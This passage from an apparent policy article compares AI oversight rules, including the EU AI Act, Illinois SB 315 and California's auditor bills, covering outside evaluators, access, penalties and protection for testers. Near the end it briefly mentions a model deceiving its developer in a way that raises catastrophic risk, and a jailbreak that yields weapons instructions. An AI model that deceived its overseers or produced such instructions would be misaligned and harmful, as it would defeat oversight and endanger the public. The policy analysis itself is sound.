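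The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception important. A developer that made little effort to find evaluators could use it every time, although the code suggests a public call for applicants as one way to search. Any reports from the evaluators go to the European Commission's AI Office along with the developer's own account of the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

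The Commission can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means. No other measure here comes as close to creating an overseer that picks its own targets. A company that breaks its duties or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

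The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recent amendment postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Even then, most developers of hiring software can assess their own compliance, while makers of medical devices will often need an outside body to do it.

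France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk.

### The measures compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord | EU AI Act and code |
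|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | AI auditors | Developers that volunteer | Six companies | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What outsiders check | Compliance with one section of the Act and the developer's framework | No compulsory check | Advanced hacking abilities | Whether controls work as intended | Systemic risks |
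| Who chooses them | The developer | The client | The government | The company | The developer; the Commission for its own evaluations |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Not set by SB 813 | The model, for up to 30 days | Undefined | Enough for the evaluation; the Commission can demand source code |
| Who sees the result | The state and the public, with redactions | The client | The government | The board committee | The AI Office |
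| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The auditor can lose its status | None | None | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million under the Act |
| Starting date | January 2028 | Criteria by January 2028; registry by January 2029 | June 2026 | Auditor by 31 December 2026 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

None of these measures protects a tester who has not asked the developer's permission. The code's promise not to retaliate comes closest, but it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted. The whistleblower rules in Illinois protect employees who work on serious safety incidents, so they would not help an academic whose account the developer has closed.

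Illinois lets uninvited testers report some of what they find. Developers must publish a way to contact them, and the state must set up a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The Act requires officials to review developers' reports but only permits them to review the public's. Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A working jailbreak for weapons instructions that nobody has yet used would usually not qualify.

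California's ban on unregistered auditors might not affect charities and journalists who test AI systems. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a charity that asks a chatbot 400 questions about voting will not have to register.
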